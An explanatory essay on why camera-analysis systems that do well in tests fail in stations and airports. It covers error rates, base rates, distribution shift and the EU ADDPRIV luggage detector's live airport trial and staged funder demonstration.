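# Moving algorithms from controlled tests into stations and airports

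## Why a system that works in tests can fail in a public place

Railway stations and airports have far more cameras than their staff can watch. SNCF, the French national railway, has about 70,000 cameras, 20,000 in stations and the rest on trains, and a few dozen people to watch them. These figures come from the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images* (2025), an evaluation required by French law of a trial of automatic camera analysis around the 2024 Olympics. The software used for this analysis looks for something the operator has chosen in advance, such as an unattended suitcase or a face on a police list, and alerts a member of staff when it finds one. Other systems, such as guide robots, work among passengers.

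Developers mostly build these systems using recorded images and test them in places they control. They can't control a station, where sunlight crosses the concourse, cleaners leave buckets out, people sit on the floor, and the operator installs new benches without telling the software supplier. A system that did well in the laboratory can then do badly, and the remedy depends on the cause. New training images will not repair a network link, and a better camera will not help if a guard has stopped reading alerts.

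### From recorded images to routine operation

The cheapest test is a benchmark, a fixed collection of recorded images with the right answers attached. ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), the international standard for testing systems that recognise people by face or fingerprint, calls this a "technology evaluation". Every developer uses the same images, so a benchmark is the fairest way to rank algorithms, and it can hold far more examples than any team could act out. But it doesn't test the lens, the network or the person who receives the alert, and often it doesn't test scale either. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) describes an experiment that added between 1,000 and 10,000 strangers to a benchmark with 202 enrolled people. Accuracy fell as the collection grew, so a system with a long watchlist is likely to be less accurate than a small benchmark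 suggests.

Benchmark scores can also be misleadingly high when test data overlaps with training data. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) tested software that looks for missing people in drone footage, and found that 66 of the 103 test images in one release of a mountain-search dataset were exact copies of training images. In a second dataset, frames from the same stretch of recording appeared in both the training and test sets. The detector found 32.7% of people with that split, but only 12.3% when each stretch was kept entirely within one set. The paper calls this comparison exploratory, but the gap is large.

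Staged events come closer to real conditions. An employee might leave a bag on purpose, or volunteers might walk past a face recognition camera. The standard's term for this is "scenario evaluation", which covers the whole system, from camera to decision, in a prototype or simulated setting. The US Department of Homeland Security built the Maryland Test Facility for this kind of testing. It has a mock inspection booth and departure areas in about 10,000 square feet, divided into three bays that can each hold up to 50 volunteers at a time. Testers can also stage events on site, using the same camera that the system will use in operation.

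Staged tests are useful because the testers know what happened. If an employee leaves twenty bags and fifteen trigger alerts, the system missed five. Their weakness is that the testers also decide what a left bag or a fall looks like. In the laboratory recordings used in *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell* (2026), the performers were much younger than the people the system was meant to protect, and the protocol required them to get up within seconds. The model correctly identified several of the staged falls as deliberate.

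A live trial runs on the real feed with members of the public present. Vemury (2022), in *Biometric and Identity Technology Testing and Standards Activities*, a presentation for the same US department, says such trials have "little experimental control". They can show whether a system meets its operator's targets in one place, but they can't settle some other questions, such as how performance differs between skin tones. Vemury recommends staged tests with volunteers for those questions.

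Organisers of a live trial, unlike those of a controlled test, don't know every event that took place. The alert log includes every false alert but not the bags that the software missed. To count misses, someone has to watch all the feeds and compare them with the log, as the Comité d'évaluation points out, and the French operators rarely did this. The committee had wanted the operators' staff to abandon objects and walk into forbidden zones during the trial to see whether alerts followed. This is probably the best design available, because it tests the software on known events in an uncontrolled setting.

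Even a live trial differs from routine operation, because the organisers pick the cameras, engineers are on call, and the staff know that someone is recording the results. Routine operation starts when the engineers leave, and it brings refurbishments, new staff and software updates. In 2022 IDSL, the organisation that staffs the Maryland facility, advised the state's legislators to shortlist face recognition suppliers on algorithm tests, then run staged tests with images and watchlists like those in the intended use. It also warned that suppliers update their algorithms often, so buyers should check that the version on sale is the version that passed. The National Academies' *Biometric Recognition* (2010) describes an earlier example of staged testing, in which Walt Disney World tried out hand and finger scanners for its theme parks in four stages, from the laboratory to operational evaluation.

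### Counting the errors

Take a system that looks for abandoned bags. If it raises an alert and there is no abandoned bag, that is a false positive. If there is one and no alert comes, that is a false negative. Three rates summarise the results, and each divides by something different:

- Precision is the number of correct alerts divided by all alerts.
- The detection rate is the number of real events caught divided by all real events.
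- The false positive rate is the number of harmless cases that trigger an alert divided by all harmless cases.

The differences between error measures are easy to miss and cause many arguments. For example, a supplier's claim of a 0.1% false positive rate and a guard's complaint that nine alerts in ten are wrong can both be true.

Results also depend on what counts as a correct alert. An alert for a cleaner's bucket may be technically right, since the bucket is an object with nobody next to it, but it is useless to security staff. Such alerts can be counted as either correct or false, so a precision figure means little unless the operator says which it chose. The Comité d'évaluation gives the harder case of a suitcase whose owner is standing beside it, just outside the picture.

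The software gives every face or object a score and sends an alert when the score exceeds a threshold that someone has set. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases misses, and no setting eliminates both.

In an invented example, a face recognition camera scans 100,000 passers-by in a day, 10 of whom are on the watchlist. The system has a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, which both sound good. It catches 8 of the 10 listed people, but it also raises an alert for 0.1% of the other 99,990, or about 100 false alerts. Precision is therefore 8 divided by 108, or about 7%.

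The culprit is the base rate, meaning how common listed people are in the crowd. Here is the same system, with the same two rates, in crowds of 100,000 that differ only in that respect:

| Listed people in the crowd | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 | 100 | under 1% |
| 10 | 8 | 100 | 7% |
| 100 | 80 | 100 | 44% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 99 | 89% |
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 90 | 99% |

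The images and software are the same in every row, so precision falls only because listed people become rarer. A staged test can look good because listed people are common in it. Suppose the testers send 100 listed volunteers and 100 unlisted ones past the camera. They can expect 80 correct alerts and probably no false ones, so they report a precision of 100%. But no false alerts among 100 unlisted people is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 3%, which would produce about 3,000 false alerts a day in a crowd of 100,000.

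If the operator raised the threshold, the false positive rate might fall to 0.01% and the detection rate to 60%. The system would then produce 6 correct alerts and 10 false ones that day, raising precision to 38%, but it would miss four listed people instead of two. Whether that is an improvement depends on who is on the list.

A second difficulty is that rare events give evaluators little data. If a system detects eight events out of ten, its measured detection rate is 80%, but the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%. Real trials can have even fewer events. SNCF recorded two crowd surges in its Olympic trial and, as the Comité d'évaluation accepts, could conclude nothing about how well the software detects them.

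### When the station differs from the training images

Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which developers built or tested a system and the data it processes in use. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) lists it among the reasons why a system with a strong benchmark score may not operate reliably. A model learns regularities in its training images, including accidental ones such as the usual size of a person in the frame or the colour of the floor. When those change, its scores change too, even if the objects it is meant to detect, such as bags, look the same.

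Such changes are common in stations, and French senators quoted by the committee had warned that a laboratory is not comparable to a station or an airport. Camera position is one cause of errors. Operators like to mount cameras high to protect them from theft and knocks, but the distance and steep angle reduce detail and increase false positives. Perspective is another cause, because in a flat image the head and shoulders of someone standing on the platform can appear to be over the track. Glare, shadows and puddles look like objects, and new furniture looks like luggage. In a crowd, people block one another from view, and a stranger who pauses beside an abandoned bag can pass for its owner.

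A system that works in tests can fail in a public place partly because its thresholds, detection zones and timings are calibrated to one camera and one place. Calibration is easier when the view is fixed. *Closed-Circuit Television Data as an Emergent Data Source* (2025) used 18 platform cameras in Washington metro stations, with poor light and poor image quality. Each camera always showed the same scene, so the neighbouring platform could be masked out just once. But calibration also depends on the conditions on the day it is done. Before the Olympics, French operators set up their systems in fine weather, and when it rained heavily they had to switch some cameras off for a while.

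When a system that worked in tests fails in a public place, it can be hard to tell which difference between the two settings caused the failure. *BMD-45* (2026) describes vehicle detectors that were trained on existing datasets and then tested on 3,000 images from traffic cameras in Bengaluru. The best detector trained on Indian dashcam footage scored 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1, which the paper attributes to the difference between the view from a windscreen and the view from a pole. But detectors trained on footage from Indian traffic cameras, which matched both the country and the kind of view, reached only 0.39, so viewpoint cannot fully explain the low scores.

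### How far accuracy falls

Research on this question predates the current generation of models. *Beyond aggregate scores* (2026) traces it from ImageNet-C, a benchmark of artificially damaged photographs, to studies of naturally occurring shifts in data. Those studies established that a model can withstand artificial damage and still need testing on data from elsewhere. The recent studies below measure the drop in performance in settings closer to public safety.

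In *OmniFall*, Schneider, Marinov and colleagues (2025) tested how well a video model trained on staged falls detects real ones. They relabelled eight public datasets of staged falls frame by frame and gathered 818 videos of real accidents. They then trained the same model on one staged dataset at a time, and tested it on both unseen clips from that dataset and the accident videos. Their main score, F1, combines precision and detection rate and runs from 0 to 100. With the largest staged dataset, the score fell from 93.0 on the staged clips to 52.3 on the real accidents. It fell from 100 to 58.8 with a second dataset, and from 72.9 to 16.9 with a third.

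The separate error rates are more informative than F1 because they do not depend on how many falls a test contains. The model trained on the largest dataset caught 91% of staged falls and 51% of real ones, while its false positive rate rose from under 1% to 13%. The model whose F1 fell to 16.9 had its detection rate drop from 58% to under 10%, while its false positive rate stayed below half a percent. An operator would notice the first model's false alarms within hours, but the second model would raise so few alarms that its failure would look like a week with few falls.

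These figures do not predict performance on a railway platform. The accident videos often come from moving cameras, and the researchers chose clips in which the fall is clearly visible. Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, used four standard datasets from fixed surveillance cameras on walkways and campuses. His detector stored what normal frames from one dataset looked like and flagged frames that looked different. He measured it by AUC, the chance that an abnormal frame scores higher than a normal one. The detector averaged 0.704 on the dataset that supplied its normal frames, but 0.499, about the same as chance, on the others. Of the image models tested, the one with the highest average AUC on the original dataset dropped the most on the others.

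Rashidi also set the threshold to catch 90% of abnormal frames and counted about 26,000 false alarms an hour on familiar scenes and 32,000 on unfamiliar ones. At ten frames a second, an hour contains only 36,000 frames, so the detector was flagging most of them. An operator should expect fewer false alarms than this, because Rashidi made the detector deliberately simple, counted every frame as a separate alarm, and did not let the software learn each new scene first, as a sensible operator would.

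A threshold set at one location can also fail at others, even with a capable detector. Venkat and Anjali trained a standard detector on images of people in mountain terrain and set its threshold at one location, aiming for 0.5 false detections per image. With the threshold unchanged, the detector averaged 0.87 across 15 new locations, or 1.7 times the target. In an earlier run, the rate was as high as 3.4 times the target. They also describe a test by Manzini and Murphy, who took a detector with 84% detection and 79% precision on a mountain-search benchmark and ran it on 18,759 frames from a real search. It gave no useful leads, missed members of the search party, and marked bushes and rocks as people.

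Newer models have narrowed the gap. Schneider and colleagues also tested two general-purpose models that take in text and video and had no training on falls. Both scored about 68 on the real accidents, higher than every model trained on staged falls. A model whose training included some real accidents scored 76. But the general models scored only about 30 when a person stayed on the ground, the case where help matters most, mainly because they labelled the person as lying down.

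Results from wildlife cameras are more encouraging. The species classifier in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) scored 0.991 on cropped images from familiar datasets, and the full system scored 0.902 on unfamiliar ones. The two figures are not strictly comparable, but the loss is modest. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that when data differs from the training data, the confidence scores of current image models stay much closer to their real accuracy than those of older models, which should help anyone who has to set a threshold.

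A good average accuracy can hide sites where a system performs poorly. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, ran a recent wildlife model on 546 fixed cameras. Its accuracy exceeded 90% at 161 of them but was only 50% to 80% at another 162. Retraining on a site's own past images often lowered accuracy, because the seasons and the animals had changed. Across the 20 cameras they examined closely, simple retraining cut average accuracy from 76% to 53%, while a more careful method raised it to 82%. A station operator therefore can't rely on a good average from other sites, because the system may still perform poorly at their station.

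### Broken links and tired staff

Some failures come from the network or the cameras rather than from what a model has learned. A camera that sends its pictures over a mobile network may deliver too few frames per second for detection to work. A knock, vandalism or maintenance can shift a camera slightly, so that the detection zone drawn on its image covers the wrong part of the floor. This causes many false positives and false negatives until staff recalibrate the camera. The Comité d'évaluation describes both faults. Benchmarks on recorded images cannot reveal either, and testing each component separately is not enough because, as Vemury warns, parts may not work together as expected.

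The French committee notes that too many false positives also make operators lose confidence in the system. Their distrust is understandable, since 93% of the alerts in the invented station above are false. But a guard who dismissed every alert without looking would miss all 8 listed people the software had correctly flagged.

Human reviewers do not catch all of an algorithm's false matches. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of faces, including pairs of different people that commercial algorithms had wrongly matched. The volunteers accepted 8.5% of the false matches made at a looser threshold and 21% of those made at the strictest, because the only errors left there were close lookalikes. They also recognised only 67% of the genuine matches. The photographs were of high quality, unlike station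 images. On the other hand, the researchers picked difficult pairs, and trained examiners would probably do better.

If those volunteers reviewed the invented station's alerts and performed as they did at their strictest threshold, they would forward about 5 of the 8 correct alerts and about 21 of the 100 false ones. Precision would rise from 7% to roughly 20%, but the share of listed people who are stopped would drop from 80% to about 54%.

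## An abandoned-luggage detector meets a working airport

In the early 2010s the European Union paid a group of universities and companies to build a camera system that would detect abandoned luggage, among other things, and delete most of what it recorded. In its first live trial at an airport, the system raised an alert about every eight seconds. The project's official summaries omit this figure, which is public because the team included Daniel Neyland, a sociologist at Goldsmiths, University of London. He joined to oversee the project's ethics and followed the engineers' meetings and tests for three years. *The Everyday Life of an Algorithm* (Neyland, 2019) describes the system in enough detail to trace much of what went wrong.

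Neyland gives the partners invented names, but the grant number in his acknowledgements, 261653, also appears on a brochure from ADDPRIV, short for "Automatic Data relevancy Discrimination for a PRIVacy-sensitive video surveillance". According to the *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the EU's database of research results, the test sites were Milan's Linate airport and Villaverde Alto, a commuter station in Madrid. SEA, which operates Linate, also describes the project on its website, Milan Airports. The other partners included Renfe, the Spanish railway, Gdańsk University of Technology in Poland, which supplied the software for detecting events, and Trinity College Dublin. A Spanish consultancy managed the work. The EU contributed €2.8 million, and the project ran from February 2011 to March 2014, according to Zazzeri on the website Cyberwatching.

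### Three promises about privacy

The project's bid promised a system that would show security staff only "relevant" images and automatically delete the rest, perhaps 95% of all footage. The system was to use existing algorithms and cameras, so that the project would not add to the surveillance that critics already objected to. The ADDPRIV brochure claims that less than 1% of surveillance footage is ever useful for detecting crime or as evidence in court.

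The project only partly kept its promise to develop no new algorithms. Gdańsk's event detection software came from an earlier EU project, INDECT, although according to CORDIS adapting it took a lot of effort. But the team also wrote software to follow a person from one camera to the next, and the official report describes the project's algorithms as "novel". In early meetings the engineers had talked about "dropping in" the existing algorithms, which Neyland came to regard as wildly optimistic.

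The other two promises depended on the detector's accuracy. If the system missed an abandoned bag, nobody would receive an alert, and the footage would normally disappear after 24 hours. If it raised too many alerts, staff would see and keep far more footage than the project had promised.

### From camera to alert

The system took its video from cameras that the airport and the station already had. The cameras varied in age, resolution and frame rate, so a component called the media proxy evened out these differences before passing the video on. Event detection software then looked for abandoned luggage, people walking against the flow, and people entering forbidden areas such as the railway tracks. The team later added route reconstruction, because security staff said a picture of a lone suitcase was of little use unless they also knew who had left it and where that person went. An operator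 received a text alert and clicked on it to watch a short clip. The system stored all other footage until it was deleted.

The luggage detector worked in stages, each relying on the one before. It started with background subtraction, a standard way of finding objects with a fixed camera. The engineers mapped the permanent features of the airport and the station while the buildings were empty. The software compared each new image with the map, ignored whatever matched, and treated the rest as possible people or objects. Making the map was laborious, but the engineers only had to repeat it when the place changed. During the project, a shopfront and the layout of the entrance to airport security both changed.

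*Extraction of stable foreground image regions for unattended luggage detection* (Szwoch, 2014), a paper from the Gdańsk group, describes a version that continually updates its background map. The map represents each pixel by five bell curves, or Gaussians, each with an average colour, a spread, and a weight that reflects how often that colour has occurred. A pixel counts as background if its new colour value falls within about 2.5 standard deviations of the average of a curve with enough weight, and as foreground otherwise. The curves shift a little with every frame, so the map can follow slow changes in daylight.

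But a suitcase also becomes background if it stays in place long enough. When someone removes it, the bare floor no longer matches the map, and the software detects a suitcase-shaped object where there is nothing. A map that never changes avoids this problem, but a patch of sunlight can easily make it inaccurate.

Next, the software had to classify the foreground shapes. The engineers used outlines because recognising people by their faces, irises or gait needed too much processing and worked reliably only if people stood still for a few seconds in a controlled space. The software described the edges of each shape with about 200 measurements and compared them with models of people, luggage, cleaners' trolleys and signposts. The engineers called the results "human-shaped objects" and "luggage-shaped objects", which was accurate because the software identified a suitcase only by an outline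 of roughly the right size and proportions. Current detectors work differently. *A System for Real-Time Detection of Abandoned Luggage* (2025), also designed for an airport, uses YOLOv11-s, a neural network that learns to recognise objects from labelled pictures.

The software only needed to draw a rectangle around each person to detect people walking the wrong way or entering a forbidden area. Rectangles were too crude for abandoned luggage, because the software had to register when a person and a bag separated. It therefore traced outlines pixel by pixel, which took more processing.

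The software also had to work out the real size of objects, since a small outline could be a suitcase nearby or a person far away. The engineers measured the space in front of each camera and used Tsai calibration to convert pixels into centimetres. The conversion used eleven coefficients, which accounted for the camera's angle and zoom, among other things.

Only then could the software apply its rule for abandoned luggage. Neyland reproduces it as a series of IF conditions with a THEN at the end:

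- IF there is a luggage-shaped object in the monitored area,
- IF it is separate from any human-shaped object,
- IF the distance between them exceeds a set limit, say 2 or 10 metres,
- IF they stay that far apart for longer than a set time, say 30 seconds or a minute,
- THEN send an alert.

The rule is sensible, but it can't correct an earlier labelling mistake. If the software has labelled a patch of wall as luggage, a passenger who walks past seems to have stood next to a bag and left it behind. Because the wall also stays still, the scene meets all the conditions and staff receive a false alert.

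### Early experiments

In the early experiments, members of the project team played the passengers. The imperfect results led the engineers to replace rectangles with outlines for luggage, but were good enough to persuade all the partners that the project was feasible.

The engineers wanted their software to be "elegant", meaning roughly that it should do just enough processing to give an acceptable result. Efficiency mattered in practice because, on the ordinary four-core computer Szwoch used, his own detector processed only about 12 frames a second at 1,280 by 960 pixels, while the cameras delivered 15. He had to shrink the images to keep up. The software also ran more slowly when many people were moving through the picture, so rush hour made detection both harder and slower.

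The engineers knew an airport would be difficult, and they joked about rebuilding it with higher ceilings, consistent lighting and flooring, and narrow spaces to channel the passengers. The items on their list match fairly well the distribution shift they were about to face.

According to CORDIS, the team first tested the combined system on video recorded at the airport, then on nine live cameras in the arrivals area. The airport tests involved more cameras, formats and frame rates than the experiments, and many more people. The engineers responded by tightening the outlines, removing shadows and filling in gaps. CORDIS says the partners identified and solved "several issues", but gives no alert counts.

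### Orphan frames

Deleting the unwanted footage was harder than the team expected. Ordinary deletion only removes the computer's reference to a file, and the contents stay on the disk until new data overwrites them. The engineers would have settled for this, but the managers and the project's ethics board wanted proof that the footage was irretrievable.

The team therefore designed a "secure erase module" with three parts. A scheduler worked through a queue of footage due for deletion. An erase agent overwrote each stretch of video and checked that it had overwritten the right one. A log generator recorded the file names, the method and the time taken, so an administrator could compare the amount deleted with what the cameras normally produced in 24 hours.

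In live tests at the airport, the module failed to collect all the video frames and their attached data, leaving behind what the team called "orphan frames". The log repeatedly showed that the deletion was incomplete. The engineers could delete everything by the ordinary, insecure method or corrupt the files by hand, but they could not get the system to delete the data both automatically and securely. Neyland describes the escape of these frames as inexplicable.

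CORDIS describes a three-drive arrangement that should avoid the problem. Two of the drives take turns storing the live video for 24 hours. While one is idle, the system copies its relevant frames to the third drive and then erases the idle drive completely. Because the system doesn't have to select individual files for deletion, no frames should be left over. CORDIS does not mention the orphan frames or report how well the three drives worked.

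### Six items expected, 2,654 alerts

The engineers first ran the system on the airport's live feed to demonstrate it to the surveillance staff who might one day use it. Staff had estimated that in six hours they would normally flag about six suspicious items that might be lost or abandoned luggage, and send a colleague to look at each. If the software found at least as many, the engineers could argue that it was as effective as ordinary surveillance and better for privacy. They started it six hours before the staff were due to arrive.

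The detector reported 2,654 items, far too many to check. The staff arrived just as the team finished collecting the results, and the team could only give the figure to the staff's manager.

The engineers later looked at a random sample of the alerts. The "abandoned luggage" included reflective surfaces, sections of wall, a couple embracing and a person studying a departure board. In one image, the software had merged a person and a suitcase into a single piece of luggage, and in another it had separated a suitcase from its owner. In a third, a person's body did not stand out from the background, so the software drew its rectangle around the head alone. It treated the head as a whole person, calculated from the small size that the person was far away, and placed them in a forbidden area.

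The errors involving walls are the most puzzling, because the walls were on the map of permanent features and the software should have ignored them. The team never solved this problem. Changing light is a plausible cause, since a sunlit wall may not match a map made when the wall was in shade.

Mistakes about people who stand still are easier to explain. Szwoch notes that his own software can detect a motionless person as a stationary object. The software relies on a later stage to recognise that the object isn't luggage. Two people embracing would be especially hard to classify, because they form a single outline that may not fit the model of a person.

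The engineers found that the software worked best at 15 frames per second, which gave enough detail without overloading the system. It also did better with a fairly high camera angle, floors that weren't shiny, and consistent lighting. It performed poorly with crowds, sunshine and large amounts of luggage, all common in airports. The recordings the team had previously shown to outside experts were made in easier conditions, which helps explain why the result was such a shock.

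### How much the figures prove

Nobody knows how many abandoned bags were in the airport during those six hours. Six was an estimate of how many items staff would usually flag, and staff can overlook bags or flag harmless ones. The engineers subtracted those six from the 2,654 alerts and assumed that the remaining 2,648 or so were wrong, which would require the system to have found all six items. They never checked the alerts one by one. Neyland does not give the size of the later sample or say whether it contained any real abandoned luggage.

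Precision was about 0.2%, or one correct alert for every 441 false ones, if all six items were among the alerts, and zero if none were. The detection rate could have been anywhere from 0% to 100%.

The detector's precision would be low even if the staff had greatly underestimated the number of suspicious items. For even one alert in ten to be correct, about 265 such items would have had to appear in six hours, 44 times as many as the staff expected.

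The count may overstate the number of separate faults. A single reflective patch of floor could have triggered an alert each time somebody walked past, and Neyland does not say whether the system grouped repeated alerts. If a few such patches caused most of the alerts, the engineers could have removed many false positives by masking those parts of the picture. In his own tests, Szwoch masked ceilings, the upper parts of walls and railway tracks because nobody could leave a bag there. But masks can't prevent false alerts from embracing couples, who may stop anywhere.

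At ten seconds per alert, an operator would have needed over seven hours to review the clips from a six-hour trial. If the trial used the nine cameras that CORDIS mentions, those clips would make up as much as 14% of all the footage. The team had intended to show operators between 1% and 5%, so on these assumptions the system failed on privacy as well as on security.

The same result looks excellent when counted per frame. Nine cameras running at 15 frames per second record about 2.9 million frames in six hours, so the false positive rate would be below 0.1%.

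The official record is more favourable than Neyland's account. *Enhancing security and privacy of surveillance cameras*, an article on CORDIS, reports that the project's solutions were "validated in real-life scenarios". This may be defensible, since the team had several kinds of validation in mind, including a scoreboard of ten legal and six ethical principles. But a reader would probably take it to mean that the detector worked at the airport. According to Neyland, further attempts to run it unaided were also disappointing, and the team still had to demonstrate a live system to its funders.

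### Similar detectors in other airport tests

Szwoch's paper helps show whether the 2,654 alerts were a freak result. He tested two luggage detectors on video from an unnamed working airport. One followed nearly the same logic as the ADDPRIV rule. It tracked every moving object by predicting its position in the next frame. If an object split in two, and one part moved away while the other stayed put, the detector raised an alert after a set time.

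This detector found all five abandoned bags in a standard set of test recordings, with four false alerts in 14 minutes. On 59 minutes of airport video, in which actors had left five bags, it found only two and raised 56 false alerts. People kept passing in front of one another, and the software lost track of who was who just as someone was leaving a bag. Szwoch and his colleagues had seen this weakness in earlier experiments, and other researchers had reported it too.

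If the ADDPRIV trial ran on nine cameras, it produced about 49 alerts per camera per hour. Szwoch's detector produced about 59 per hour of airport video. The comparison is rough because the camera count is an assumption and the two airports may differ, but it suggests that the Linate result was fairly normal for this kind of software in a busy terminal. Szwoch's measured precision of 3.4% was higher than 0.2% largely because his actors left five bags in an hour.

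Instead of following people, his other detector looked for groups of foreground pixels whose colour had stayed nearly constant for ten seconds, even if somebody had briefly walked in front of them. It then checked whether the group had the shape of a piece of luggage, using 200 examples of luggage and 200 of other objects, which he took from about eight hours of airport recordings. If no one was near the object for another set period, the software raised an alert. In almost 16 hours of airport video, again with actors, this detector found 22 of 23 abandoned bags and raised four false alerts, a precision of 85%.

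Szwoch then ran it on four live cameras at the airport for 12 days. It raised 69 alerts, eight of them for luggage that really was abandoned. False alarms fell from about six a day per camera in the staged recordings to about 1.3, which Szwoch thinks may be partly due to better video quality. Precision still dropped to 12%, because real abandoned bags were much rarer than staged ones. The actors had left a bag about every 40 minutes, whereas the live system found one for every 144 hours of video.

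Ten of the 61 false positives were irrelevant alerts, triggered by objects that people really had left behind, such as empty luggage carts. Counting these alerts as correct would raise precision from 12% to 26%.

Szwoch considers 1.3 false alerts per camera per day acceptable in practice. For four cameras it probably is, since staff would handle only about five a day. An airport with 500 connected cameras could expect about 640 a day at the same rate, or one every two and a quarter minutes. The number of missed bags is unknown, because the airport's security policy prevented Szwoch from establishing what had happened in front of the cameras.

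## How the same team staged its demonstrations for funders

A few weeks after the live trial at Linate, where it had raised 2,654 alerts, the ADDPRIV system detected an abandoned bag in a demonstration for the project's funders. The engineers hadn't fixed the detector, which still gave disappointing results when left to run by itself. But they had found one place in the airport where it worked, and an airport employee had spent two days practising how to leave a bag there.

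Outsiders seldom see how developers prepare a demonstration, but Neyland attended the meetings, and his notes record who proposed what.

### What the team feared

Neyland writes that the first steps into a less controlled environment made the computer scientists anxious. Until then, team members had played the passengers, in places with suitable floors and lighting. After the live trial, the team risked breaking its promises to the funders, the airport, and the academics and ethics experts who had assessed the project.

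The partners met to decide what to do, and the mood got worse when a computer scientist pointed out that the original project description promised the funders a demonstration at the railway station as well as the airport. The team was already struggling to map the airport. The station also had cameras mounted too low, changing light, several kinds of flooring and many people.

One of the computer scientists said that the system didn't work well enough and that the team should use recorded data. Nobody replied. The same person then asked the project coordinator, "do you want to tell the truth?", and again nobody replied. Neyland suggests that the partners stayed silent because they disagreed about who was to blame for the live trial, and because some may have felt that recorded data would undermine the whole demonstration.

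A failure would have hurt the consultancy that coordinated the project more than the university researchers. The researchers were building on a decade of earlier work and expected to continue it after the project, so they could treat a poor result as a reason for more research. The consultancy had joined because it hoped to sell the system, so it needed the system to work, or at least appear to.

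Researchers who build care robots face the same difficulty. *Robot Drama* (2024) examines how they deal with the gap between what funders expect and what the robots can do.

### Three audiences

Neyland ran the demonstrations for ethics experts, who included academics, data protection officers, politicians and civil liberties groups. He also held sessions at three conferences. He couldn't show real passengers because they had not consented, so he played recordings of team members acting suspiciously. The videos showed the boxes that the software drew around people and objects, and a few seconds of footage before and after each alert. He told his audiences that the footage was recorded and the people in it were colleagues, and he invited criticism.

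Neyland also told the experts that the videos gave a more or less realistic picture of the system, which he believed at the time. After the live trial, he questioned the computer scientists and learned that they could manage the system's accuracy by controlling its input. The recordings contained only unproblematic footage, so the experts had discussed the ethics of a much more accurate system than the one that existed. Neyland had unknowingly misled them, and he later called himself naive.

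The airport's surveillance staff saw the system perform at its worst. The team had prepared to compare the software's detections with the staff's own, but had done almost nothing to control what the audience would see. Neyland describes the attempt as recklessly confident. CORDIS lists demonstrations to future operators as a main part of the project's evaluation, but doesn't give their results.

For the funders, the team took no such risk.

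### Recorded successes for the station

The coordinator decided the airport demonstration had to be live. For the station, he wanted to "record an idealised version of the system", and he proposed telling the funders' reviewers that there had not been time to switch the equipment between the sites. He added that this would match the original project description. When several people looked as if they wanted to respond, he closed the discussion.

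The computer scientists planned to choose footage from the best-placed cameras, recorded at quiet times, with one kind of floor and one kind of lighting. They would then run the software on it and record the responses, repeating this until they had a series in which every response was correct. Team members considered recorded footage more acceptable if the software's responses to it were not also selected, but the team ended up selecting both the footage and the responses.

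Showing only selected clips can make almost any detector look good. If a detector catches an abandoned bag in only 20% of attempts, its developers still have an 89% chance of recording at least one success in ten independent attempts. They can then show a successful clip and discard the rest, including any with false alerts, so the audience sees a detector that makes no mistakes.

### One spot in the airport

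The coordinator insisted that the live demonstration feature abandoned luggage. He called it the "king" of event detection because the computer scientists and funders considered it the hardest event to detect. The team could not count on a passenger to leave a bag at the right moment, so an airport employee in plain clothes would leave one instead.

Because the team staged the event, they could choose everything else about it. They chose late morning or early afternoon, between the busy periods, so that fewer people would walk between the camera and the bag.

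Next the team considered the bag's appearance. The software looked for objects that differed from the background, so one computer scientist reasoned that a colourful bag would be easier to detect than a black one. A colleague suggested wrapping the bag in an orange high-visibility vest, but the coordinator thought the reviewers would find that suspicious. They also considered a yellow recycling bin, which was about the right size and might pass for luggage from a distance. Eventually they wrapped a team member's bag in yellow printed paper and compared it with an ordinary one. The paper made little difference, and the results for both were disappointing.

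Location mattered much more. In one small part of the airport, the software seemed to work every time. Neyland and Möllers, in *Algorithmic IF…THEN rules and the conditions and consequences of power*, mention areas towards the rear of the terminal, away from daylight, with non-reflective grey floor tiles. The bag also had to stand where no pillar would hide it, and the employee had to walk away along a route with the same light and flooring.

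The employee had to leave the bag in an exact position. In early attempts, the computer scientists directed the employee by phone and kept asking for small adjustments, which the funders would have noticed. The coordinator suggested marking the best points on the floor with a pen, but cleaners would have removed the marks within the remaining month. A computer scientist proposed using tape that neither the camera nor the reviewers, who would be watching from another room, could see. After two days of rehearsal, the employee could leave the bag in the right place without hesitating, and the software raised an alert.

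At the final preparation meeting, Neyland objected that the plan was hard to reconcile with the accountability and transparency generally expected of an ethical project. Most of his colleagues agreed, since this was a research project. They decided to tell the funders that the event was staged and that the person with the bag worked for the airport, and to give the employee instructions in front of the funders. The demonstration went ahead on those terms and succeeded.

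Statistically, the demonstration proved very little. One success in one attempt is compatible with any detection rate from 2.5% to 100%, using the usual 95% confidence interval, and even that range applies only to this spot and this kind of event. The demonstration revealed even less about false positives. If the system had watched the same cameras as in the live trial and performed equally badly, it would have raised about 74 other alerts in a ten-minute demonstration. Neyland doesn't say in either account how many cameras were running, whether other alerts appeared on the screen, or whether anyone told the funders about the earlier trial.

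### Experiments and displays

Public demonstrations of technology are now so common that Rosental, in *Demonstration Dynamics at a High-Tech Event*, speaks of a "demonstration society". Sociologists have studied them for decades and often cite a train crash staged in 1984 by Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board, which moved spent nuclear fuel by rail. To reassure the public, the board drove a diesel train at 100 miles an hour into one of its fuel containers, and millions watched on television. Collins and Pinch (2002), in *Crash!*, quote the board's chairman, Sir Walter Marshall, telling the cameras that if this did not convince people, nothing would.

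Harry Collins had argued in 1988 that such an event is closer to a "display of virtuosity" than an experiment. Critics of an experiment can examine the failed attempts and the judgements that went into it, but the organisers of a display show the public only the polished result. Viewers are then likely to treat a particular case as a general one. One container had survived one crash, but Marshall claimed that the containers were safe. In the same way, the ADDPRIV team showed one bag in one place, while the project was meant to find any bag anywhere in the terminal.

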